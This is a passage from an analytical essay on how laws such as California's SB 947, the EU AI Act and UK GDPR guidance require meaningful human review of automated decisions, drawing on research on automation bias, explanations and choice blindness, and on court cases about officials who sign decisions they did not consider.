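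SB 947 has two other provisions that make it riskier to fake a review. First, the employer must give the employee written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. Like the mortgage affidavits, and unlike a bare signature, this notice is false if nobody did the work. Second, once someone has shown that an employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. In the earlier Uber litigation, the courts disagreed over how much the company had to prove about its reviewers. SB 947 largely settles that question in advance, although an employer can still argue about the meaning of "primarily".

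### Article 14 and the second reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs how companies build high-risk systems, which they must design so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Under a separate article, organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

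Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. A company can put a warning on the screen, but verifying that overseers are aware seems hard, and it is unclear how much awareness would help. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment probably knew that software can be wrong, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

Almost everything the article requires is a capacity, such as the ability to override the system. A benefits office could buy a system with an excellent override button and a clear display, then give its officer 90 seconds to review each file. The manufacturer would have a good case that it had complied. Whether the office had complied would depend on how much "support" it had to give the officer, and the act sets no minimum time per file.

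For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In the benefits office, the conscientious officer described earlier misses 3 of the day's 12 wrong recommendations. If a second officer with the same hit rate worked independently, and a refusal went out only when both agreed, they would miss fewer than one a day on average. They would also wrongly overturn about 23 correct refusals instead of 12, since either officer could block one.

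Those figures assume that the two officers reach their judgments separately. If both trust the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second confirmation adds little. EU or national law can also lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most obvious uses of the technology.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed amendments that delay it until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, public benefits and biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

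### Steps, capacities and results

The table sorts the conditions by what an organisation would have to prove: that someone took a step in the particular case, that the reviewer had a capacity such as training or authority, or that reviewers actually control decisions.

| Text | Steps | Capacities | Demonstrated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European guidelines on GDPR Article 22** | Consider all the relevant data | Authority and competence to change the decision | Actual influence on the result, on a strict reading |
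| **ICO draft guidance on UK Article 22A** | Assess every decision before acting on it; take account of the relevant data; keep a record | Ability to influence the outcome; discretion and authority to alter it; training and qualifications | Actual impact on the outcome, on a strict reading |
| **California privacy regulations** | Review and analyse the output and other relevant information | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output; authority to make or change the decision | None |
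| **SB 947** | Corroborate the output; discard it if corroboration fails or the reviewer finds it faulty; notify the employee | None stated | None |
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Two separate confirmations, for remote biometric identification | Understanding, monitoring and interpreting; awareness of automation bias; power to disregard, override, reverse or stop; competence, training and authority of the two verifiers | None |
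| **Dutch guidance, with detail from the draft** | Consider all relevant factors, including some that the algorithm lacks | Competence, discretion, authority and support; manageable workload; suitable interface and timing | Testing and monitoring |

SB 947 is the hardest to classify. A search for corroboration can succeed or fail, but its result concerns the employee's case and doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed a bad output. The entries for "actual influence" and "actual impact" depend on a reading that a court might reject. The clearest demand for evidence about how the review performs is in the Dutch guidance, which isn't binding.

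The texts in the table require much more than a signature, but most of the added conditions describe a reviewer who is well placed to catch errors. No text sets a maximum caseload, a minimum time per file or the share of errors a reviewer must catch.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

In March 2026, the ICO published findings on how employers apply the UK test. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it had worked with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers used software that scored job applicants on written answers or skills tests. Most considered the software decision support because they required hiring managers to look at the scores and select candidates themselves.

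The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and the ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all.

One case study describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions. The employer had met most of the conditions that concern capacity, because the manager had information, training and authority, but the manager did not properly review the reds.

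The same manager therefore reviewed some candidates and rubber-stamped others in a single afternoon. If an employer had described its process by the attention it gave to successful applicants, the description would have been accurate but would still have misled the people it turned down. The problem is harder for the benefits office because all 240 of its recommendations are refusals, so every file is red.

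The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not publish how many failed the test, so the findings can't show how common the problem is across the economy. Volunteers may be more careful than average, but they may also have come forward because they were unsure of their position. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, which the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely, which suggests that full automation is common too.

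The ICO gave employers a choice. They can ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the legal safeguards, which include telling candidates, letting them contest the result and providing human intervention on request. The choice exists because UK law now generally permits automated decisions with safeguards, whereas Article 22 of the EU's GDPR starts from a prohibition. It makes it easier for employers to be honest, because a British employer that admits its red rejections are automatic must redesign forms and answer complaints but may not have to stop. It also allows an office to send out simple refusals automatically and have its officers spend their time on doubtful ones, as long as the office doesn't claim that they reviewed everything.

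### Paperwork and the cost of pretending

Critics of conditions can argue that organisations will turn each one into a document. The benefits office could file a training certificate, a job description stating that officers may override the system, and a form on which the officer ticks "I have considered all relevant information". If the form takes 15 seconds, it uses a sixth of the officer's time for the file. A coalition of business groups made a related complaint about the June version of SB 947, warning of "significant compliance burdens". Ben Green, a researcher of oversight policies, goes further and argues that many such policies assume abilities that people don't reliably have.

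The British evidence gives this objection some support. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations adopting AI, in which 84% said that they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Those figures cover all kinds of AI use, so they don't directly contradict the recruitment findings. But most of the recruitment employers would also have said that they check AI outputs, and many would have believed that they do.

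A review can still be faked under these conditions, but faking it takes more work and leaves evidence. Under the signature clause, an officer can fake a day's work in eight minutes. Typing a reason specific to each file, at 20 seconds a reason, would add 80 minutes. This requirement is a weaker barrier than it used to be, because a language model can now write 240 plausible reasons almost at once. An office can't generate staff time in the same way, so conditions that require enough hours for the caseload are harder to fake than conditions that require text.

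The penalty also affects whether the extra cost deters anyone. Suppose that corroborating one dismissal under SB 947 takes two hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, or $100. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that considered only the penalty would save money by pretending to corroborate if it expected to be caught less than one time in five. It would also have to consider other consequences, such as an order to reinstate the employee. But employees can't bring their own lawsuits under the act, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), so enforcement depends on the labor commissioner and public prosecutors having time to investigate.

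The evidence is the stronger part of the reply. The recruitment employers could show that a manager had clicked on each rejection, and under a rule that required only a signature, that would have ended the inquiry. Because the law required meaningful involvement, the ICO could examine what the managers had read and conclude that the clicks were not enough. The paperwork helped because the ICO could compare the managers' behaviour with their training, which required them to review every score.

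Some conditions are easier to verify than others. An auditor can check access rights, staffing levels and the times at which officers opened files without relying on anyone's account of their own diligence. The auditor can't check awareness of automation bias this way, and can't check independence until a manager punishes someone. A drafter who expects bad faith should therefore put the most weight on conditions that appear in records the reviewer doesn't write. In the benefits office, the rota and the case count would be enough to start with.

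## Requiring that the human understands the decision

Time, training and access to the file matter mostly because they help a reviewer understand the case. A drafter could instead require understanding directly, with a clause such as "the officer must understand each refusal before signing it". This is an outcome requirement, because it requires a state of mind without specifying how the officer reaches it. However, the clause is ambiguous, because there are at least three things the officer might have to understand.

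Suppose the benefits office must refuse anyone with more than $10,000 in savings, and the system recommends refusing a claimant whose bank account holds $12,400. Of that money, $5,000 is compensation for an injury, which the rules exclude. The claimant therefore has $7,400 in countable savings, and the refusal is wrong. An officer might understand:

- the facts of the case, including where the $5,000 came from;
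- the grounds of this recommendation, which are that the system compared the whole balance with the limit;
- how the system behaves and fails in general, which here means that it never reads the descriptions beside payments and so counts money that the rules exclude.

An officer can have any one of these without the others. One officer sees only the word "refuse" on the screen and doesn't know why the system recommends it, but has read the bank statement, knows the savings rule and can see that the claimant qualifies. A second reads "savings of $12,400 exceed the limit", understands the grounds and signs without opening the statement, because they would justify a refusal if the figure were right. A third has read the supplier's test report and knows about the excluded payments, and therefore knows that some refusals are probably wrong. But this officer hasn't checked which of the day's 240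 claimants received any of those payments, so doesn't know that this refusal is wrong.

Only the officer who read the statement catches the error. An officer who knew how the system fails could catch such errors much faster, though, by searching the day's files for compensation payments and reading those first. Participants in the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* came to want this kind of knowledge. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and using them to decide where to look for undeserved points. The workshops explored what overseers wanted, which is weaker evidence that such knowledge helps than a count of the errors they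 caught would be.

If a clause says only that officers must understand "the decision", an organisation can choose whichever meaning is easiest to satisfy. That will usually be the grounds for the decision, since software can display a reason on every screen.

### Testing for understanding

An examiner can't observe understanding directly but can ask questions that are hard to answer without it. For example, the examiner could change a fact and ask the officer to predict whether the system would still recommend refusal if the claimant's balance were $9,800.

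Every file that reaches this officer is a recommended refusal, so an officer who always answers "refuse" will do well on the test unless about half the changes in the questions would flip the result. The questions also need to include cases that the system gets wrong. For a claimant with $7,400 in savings and $5,000 in compensation, the correct prediction is "refuse", because the system will make its usual mistake. An officer who predicts "pay" has applied the law correctly but doesn't understand the system. However, an officer who doesn't know the law can still pass the test by predicting the mistake without recognising it as one.

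The examiner could instead ask which fact would reverse the recommendation. "A balance under $10,000" is correct for the system. "Proof that $5,000 was compensation" is correct under the law but wouldn't change the system's output. Asking for both answers is useful because the difference between them shows the error. An officer can fake the answer about the system by reversing the reason on the screen, turning "savings exceed the limit" into "savings below the limit". An officer who names the right fact may also never have checked whether the system's information about it was correct.

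Asking officers when the system should not be trusted tests whether they understand its general behaviour. The examiner needs a list of known failures to mark the answers, so the test can't cover undiscovered ones. Officers can also memorise the list and still fail to recognise an example. A test that gives them ten files and asks which need a closer look would be harder to pass from memory, though this comes close to planting errors and measuring what officers catch.

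None of these questions tests whether the officer knows the claimant's circumstances. To test that, the examiner could close the file and ask the officer where the claimant's money came from. Even good answers to every question show only that the officer is able to understand a decision. The same officer may understand very little of the decisions they issue when they spend 90 seconds on each file.

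### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

Organisations usually try to help reviewers understand a decision by showing them how the system works or why it made a recommendation. An early set of experiments found that this can make people better at predicting what a system will do but worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments, about 1,000 of them with help from a simple statistical model. Some of those participants could see the model's formula, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features of the apartment or all eight. All versions of the model gave the same prices for the same apartments.

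For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. The researchers scored the guess as |*m* − *u*|, where *m* is the model's price and *u* is the participant's guess, so a lower score meant a better grasp of the model. Participants then saw the model's price and gave their own. Those who could see the two-feature formula had the lowest scores.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which led to large mistakes on odd apartments. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the formula kept their own estimates *closer* to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. The effect may depend on how odd the apartment is, because the two groups did not differ significantly in either experiment in how far they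 moved from the model's price on a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. It seems that studying the system can distract people from the case. This supports hiding the recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional decision.

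These participants were laypeople looking at coefficients, whereas current systems can produce written explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose listings so that the advice matched the judgement of three car experts exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation. Separately, half also saw the AI's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the technical specifications alone.

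| What participants saw | Hit rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| **Written explanation** | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| **Overall advice only** | 41.9% | 30.2% |
| **Separate photo and specification assessments as well** | 35.8% | 25.3% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from roughly 62% to 65%. The whole gain came from people overriding good advice less often. They also overrode bad advice slightly less often, but that drop could easily be chance, and the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

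Showing the separate assessments did more harm, lowering the hit rate by a statistically significant six points. People took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a sign that the advice was right, but the researchers had arranged the listings so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the two assessments matched. In most real systems, agreement probably is some evidence that the advice is right, so trusting it would be less of a mistake. Seeing the two assessments conflict, which could have prompted people to look harder, didn't change their decisions.

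If the study's rates with and without explanations applied to the benefits office, adding explanations would cut the officer's mistaken overrides from about 69 a day to about 58. About seven of the 12 wrongful refusals would be sent with or without explanations. The exact figures wouldn't carry over, since the office's system is right far more often and its officers aren't judging cars. But a manager who measured only accuracy would see an improvement even though explanations hadn't helped the claimants who lose money they are owed. As with the unread signatures, following the AI every time would have been more accurate. It would have scored 75% in the study, while even the group that saw both explanations and separate assessments scored 66.9%.

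Other research mostly agrees, with some exceptions. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing beyond the recommendation. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on wrong answers in particular, and work suggesting that whether people can verify a claim for themselves is a better predictor of reliance. This last finding suggests that explanations would be more useful if they pointed to evidence people could check. An officer can't check "Savings exceed the limit", but can use "balance of $12,400, bank statement, page 3" to find the page where the compensation payment appears. The officer can read that page in 90 seconds, but not the whole file. However, the system might cite the page with the balance when the letter about the compensation is on page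 7.

### The argument from understanding to control

If explanations do so little for error-catching, it is fair to ask why understanding matters to control at all. The usual argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person controls a decision only if they can change it when it needs changing.
2. They can do that only if they can tell when it needs changing.
3. They can tell that only if they understand the decision.
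4. So nobody controls a decision that they don't understand.

Gaube and colleagues hold something close to the first two premises, since they make the capacity to intervene depend on both understanding and causal influence. An officer who overrides files by tossing a coin changes decisions without recognising anything, but this is a weak objection to the premises. The officer would reverse right and wrong refusals at the same rate, so this form of control would be of little use to claimants. The third premise is the weak one because it doesn't specify what the person must understand.

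A train passenger who knows nothing about signalling, the timetable or how the brakes work sees that the doors have closed on someone's coat and that the train is starting to drag the person along the platform. The passenger pulls the emergency brake and the train stops. This is real control over whether the train keeps moving, and it depends only on knowing the facts of the case. An officer in the benefits office would be in the same position if the system recommended refusing a claim because the claimant had died, and the claimant was standing at the counter.

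The brake gives the passenger no control over dangers they can't see, such as a red signal around the next bend, and the passenger can only use it to stop the train. A critic could say that this is a veto rather than control, and would be right about steering the train. For a benefits officer, whose main job is to stop wrongful refusals, a veto may cover most of what matters, but only for errors that are visible in the file.

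A doctor who prescribes a drug whose mechanism is unknown has a different kind of understanding. Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades without an agreed account of how it works. They know from trials and long experience which patients it tends to help, what dose is dangerous and what harm to look for. They test the patient's blood and lower the dose if the lithium level is too high. Because they know the patient and how the drug behaves and fails, they can control the treatment without knowing why it works.

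This is encouraging for anyone overseeing an AI system that nobody can fully explain, but the doctor relies on other people's extensive testing of the drug and on blood tests that show within days whether something is going wrong. A benefits officer may have no figures on which kinds of claim the system gets wrong, and may never hear what happened to a claimant after a refusal. Lithium also stays the same, whereas a supplier can update the software overnight and make last month's error figures useless.

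Both examples count against the third premise if "understand the decision" means understanding the system's grounds or its inner workings. They are compatible with a weaker version, that people control only the errors they could recognise. Recognising an error takes some knowledge of the case, and knowing how the system fails usually helps. The system's grounds help people recognise errors mainly by showing them where to look. An officer may also need the grounds to tell the claimant why the office refused the claim.

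### The one who decides must hear

US courts dealt with a duty to understand decisions long before anyone applied one to AI. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agencies that traded livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, an acting secretary heard the lawyers' arguments, and the Secretary signed an order stating that it followed "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies alleged that the Secretary had read neither the evidence nor their briefs, and knew about the case only from talking to staff.

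The government answered that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that letting losing parties challenge how a signed order was decided could paralyse the agencies that issue such orders. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the livestock traders. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote, meaning that the official who makes the findings must consider and appraise the evidence. The order's statement that this had happened was not conclusive, because otherwise an official could avoid the statute's conditions "by mere assertion". The Court sent the case back so that the traders could try to prove their allegation.

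*Morgan* imposes a demanding duty concerning the facts of the case. The ruling lets subordinates take, sift and analyse evidence, which is much of what the benefits office's system does when it summarises a file. Whether a court would treat software as a competent subordinate is an open question. But an officer who looks only at the recommendation is doing roughly what the livestock agencies accused the Secretary of doing.

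In 1941, the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court for the fourth time. A trial court had let the market agencies question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan*, the Supreme Court said that he should never have been questioned this way. It compared him to a judge, whose responsibility such questioning would destroy. His testimony had in fact helped him, since it showed that he handled the enormous record much as judges do. The Court later allowed exceptions, chiefly where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

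The two rulings work poorly together. The official must have considered the evidence, but a challenger usually can't question the official, who is the only person who knows whether that happened. That leaves the government's long-standing presumption that officials do their duty, and outside evidence such as which papers reached the official and how long the official had them.

Even striking evidence of that kind may not be enough. Alexander Schmidt signed final food-labelling regulations within 13 days of becoming head of the US Food and Drug Administration in July 1973. The hearing record ran to more than 32,000 pages, according to Quimbee's *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Food and Drug Administration*, so he would have had to read nearly 2,500 pages a day to finish it. He also signed 14 other final regulations, 13 proposed ones and six notices in that period. According to the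 opinion published by Justia, the regulations still stated that the commissioner had considered the evidence. The appeals court refused the challengers' request to take Schmidt's testimony and accepted that a commissioner could rely on summaries and discussions with staff.

This protection covers government officials whose decisions are under review, and it wouldn't stop a company from questioning its own reviewers. Lawyers questioned the mortgage robo-signers under oath, and the signers' answers were damaging. But questioning a benefits officer may reveal little, even where the law allows it. An officer who signed 240 refusals in one day in March is unlikely to remember a particular one in September, and may sincerely describe what they usually do instead.

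The prediction tests don't fill this gap, because passing one in June doesn't show that the officer understood a particular file in March. If the claimant with the compensation payment argued that nobody had understood the case, the best evidence would probably be the software's log, which might show that the officer had the file open for 90 seconds and never opened the bank statement. The dispute would then be about whether the officer had opened a document, even though the clause requires the officer to understand the decision.

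## Requiring that the human can explain the decision

A claimant can't observe what an officer understood, but can ask why the office refused the claim. A drafter might therefore write "the officer must be able to explain each refusal". This requires the officer to have an ability, whereas "the officer must give reasons" would require the officer to take a step. Both versions are ambiguous, because people use "explain" in three ways.

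Take the claimant with $12,400 in the bank, $5,000 of which is compensation that the savings rule excludes. An officer explaining this refusal could offer:

- an explanation of how the system produced its output, such as "it compared the whole balance with the $10,000 limit";
- a justification of the decision, such as "the claimant's countable savings are over the limit";
- an account of what moved the officer, such as "the screen said refuse, and I had 40 files left".

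The explanation of the system is accurate, although the refusal is wrong. The justification would be good if it were true, but the countable savings are only $7,400. The account of what led the officer to the decision is the best evidence of whether anyone exercised control, but an officer is unlikely to put it in a letter.

Different people can supply each of these. The supplier's engineers could explain the system without seeing the claim, and a lawyer who had never seen the system could justify the refusal. Only the officer can say what led them to the decision, and they may be mistaken.

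### The right to an explanation in EU law

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing.

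An Austrian court found in 2019 that this didn't explain enough. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, refused because it considered that the company had met its obligation, although the company had given no further information since the ruling.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles the customer to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" matters because a second Austrian court saw clear signs that the company's account was contrary to the facts, since a very good score doesn't explain a refusal. If that is right, the company had described a calculation that didn't produce the decision. The Court of Justice said that the company must explain how it reached the result behind the refusal. If the company claims that trade secrets prevent this, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which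 decides how much the customer may see.

The Court also held that giving a formula or listing every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that an Austrian court might accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. But such an explanation can mislead. If the benefits office truthfully wrote, "With $10,000 or less in your account, you would have received the payment," the claimant might spend $2,400 to qualify for money that the law already owes them.

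In April 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority published draft guidelines on the same right and invited comments until 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations would have to describe the process in general terms to everyone, usually before the decision. People who ask would also get a specific explanation covering the data used, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores and how the data relate to the outcome.

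PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes an example from the draft in which a Finnish man asked why his loan application had been automatically rejected. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A justification such as "insufficient creditworthiness" would have concealed this, which is a strong argument for requiring organisations to explain the system as well as justify the decision.

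In another example, someone asks a language model for the square root of 9, and it answers "3" and adds that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. The authority therefore doesn't accept a model's explanation of itself as valid under the GDPR. For the most opaque models, it knows of no technique that explains enough, and it expects organisations to work out before deployment whether they can meet the duty. If the final guidelines keep this position, organisations may be unable to use such models lawfully for fully automated decisions.

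The ruling and the draft both concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the benefits officer's review counts as meaningful, the claimant may have to rely on the officer's own reasons instead.

### Reasons given at the time and afterwards

Administrative law often requires public bodies to give reasons, and courts distinguish between reasons officials recorded when they made a decision and reasons they supplied later. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have generally judged an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2020 to the government's decision to end DACA, a programme protecting from deportation many people who came to the United States as children. Nine months after the government's decision, a new secretary of homeland security had issued a memo with further reasons. The Court said that the department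 could elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision, but could not defend the old decision on new grounds. In *Ermakov*, a 1995 homelessness case, the English Court of Appeal similarly allowed officials to clarify their recorded reasons later but generally not to replace them.

Suppose the benefits office refuses a claim in March because of the claimant's savings. In September, after the claimant proves that $5,000 of the savings was compensation, the office replies that the claimant also missed an interview. That may be true and may be enough to refuse the claim, but it isn't why the officer refused it in March. Under the American rule, the office would have to make a new decision based on the missed interview, and the claimant could then respond to it.

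The rule stops lawyers from inventing reasons months later, but it is less effective against a reviewer who invents one within a minute of seeing the recommendation. If the system recommends refusal at 10:01 and the officer types a reason at 10:02, the reason is on record before the letter goes out, even though the officer may have made it up to fit the recommendation.

### Defending a choice one did not make

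People can produce such reasons easily. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

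Participants immediately noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those who said only afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Participants had either two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Even those with unlimited time and dissimilar faces immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons participants gave for swapped photographs and the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, so those reasons couldn't have come from the original choice. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

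Later experiments have repeated the basic result. In a computerised version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants immediately noticed 16.9% of swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested a task closer to the benefits officer's. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers, chose the better one and explained their choice. Four times, the page showed each person the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps. The reasons they gave for the swaps they missed were about as long as their genuine reasons and took about as long to write.

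The main dispute is over whether people really fail to notice the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards picked out 84% from a sheet showing all the pairs. Their pupils also widened at swapped photographs they didn't mention, which suggests surprise. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, compared with 83% for the colour photographs. This lower figure makes it harder to tell whether the participants in 2005 had noticed more than they said.

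Ten of the 41 participants never objected to a swap. Of those ten, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures they were shown. The dispute matters less for someone drafting a rule about reasons than it does for psychologists. If Johansson and colleagues are right, people can sincerely defend a decision that wasn't theirs. If Grassi and colleagues are right, people will often knowingly defend such a decision because the situation seems to call for it. An officer who has a quota to meet and must fill in a box marked "reasons" is in much the same situation.

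These experiments probably overstate the problem for more important decisions. Choosing a face had no consequences, and people seem to notice more swaps when they know and care about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps. When an official refuses benefits, someone else can also check the stated reason against the file and the legal rule.

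But the officer's account of what influenced them is hard to check even when it is honest. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are sometimes unaware that something influenced their response. In one of their experiments, which Wu describes, people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, an officer influenced by the word "refuse" in red letters might sincerely give the bank balance as the reason.

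### Finding out by trying to explain

People also overestimate how well they could explain something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. This overestimate, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or film plots.

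A certificate stating that officers could explain the system is therefore weak evidence, even if they are all honest. Asking for the explanation would be better. Writing one can also help the officer, who may realise while trying to explain why the $12,400 counts as savings that they haven't checked.

That benefit depends on the officer writing the reason. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If the system drafts the reason, the officer loses a chance to discover a gap in their understanding and may also become more confident.

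### Signing reasons that a machine drafted

In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*). Wingate's order referred to parties and declarations that didn't exist, and Neals's opinion contained fake quotations (ABA Journal, *Who or what is to blame*). The judges told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and an intern had used ChatGPT. Both said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025).

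Skipping the review was a human mistake, and two cases don't show how common the problem is. But federal judges have more independence and legal training than benefits officers do, and they still put their names to reasons that nobody had properly checked.

Britain's Home Office uses AI much more routinely. The campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the ministry uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise cases and one to search policy. Claimants aren't told, and the ministry's experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. A failed summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. But although claimants can correct the record of their interview,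 they can't see the summary that the decision-maker reads. Even an official who writes the whole refusal personally could repeat a mistake from the summary.

Doctors' experience is more encouraging and shows that people don't always sign whatever a machine writes. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few AI-drafted replies to patients, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent.

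The clinicians had advantages that the benefits officer lacks. In simulations they spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note, three times as long as the officer has for a whole file. A doctor who was in the room can also compare the note with what the patient said. Even so, *For the record* warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what isn't there. The overlooked compensation payment is an omission of this kind.

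### Two letters refusing the same claim

The case for requiring reasons is that they expose a decision to challenge, even if they are poor proof of what the reviewer was thinking. How well they do this depends on what they contain. The office could send the claimant either of these letters:

> After careful consideration of all the evidence, we have decided that you do not meet the financial conditions for this payment.

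> Your account held $12,400 on 3 March (bank statement, page 3). We found no money in it that the savings rule excludes. The limit is $10,000, so we cannot pay you.

The office could send the first letter to every claimant it refuses on financial grounds. A claimant who receives it can appeal but doesn't know what to prove. The second letter contains a false statement that the claimant can disprove with the compensation letter on page 7 of the file. To write that statement honestly, the officer would have to look through the deposits, and might find the mistake before the claimant does.

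Citing the file isn't enough. "Your balance of $12,400 (page 3) exceeds the limit of $10,000" is specific and true, but the claimant might not realise that the compensation matters. The second letter is better because it also addresses the exclusion. A drafter should therefore require a finding on each condition that could change the result, with a page reference for each finding that relies on a document.

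Citations do make fabrications easier to catch. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports a Canadian case in which a judge said that a phantom citation undermined the decision. People could look up the citation and find that it didn't exist, whether a person or an AI had invented it. Wingate now requires staff to print every cited case and attach it to the final draft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. An officer could likewise attach the cited page of a bank statement in seconds. This would prevent officers from citing documents that don't exist, but they could still misread real ones.

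If officers had to write their reasons before they saw the recommendation, they couldn't simply make the reasons fit it. The office would have to mix in claims that the system recommends paying, because otherwise officers would know that every recommendation was a refusal. Spending ten minutes on each of 12 randomly chosen refusals would take an officer two hours and leave about 63 seconds for each of the other 228. On average, fewer than one of the 12 refusals would be wrong, so the exercise would do more to test the officer's reasoning than to protect that day's claimants.

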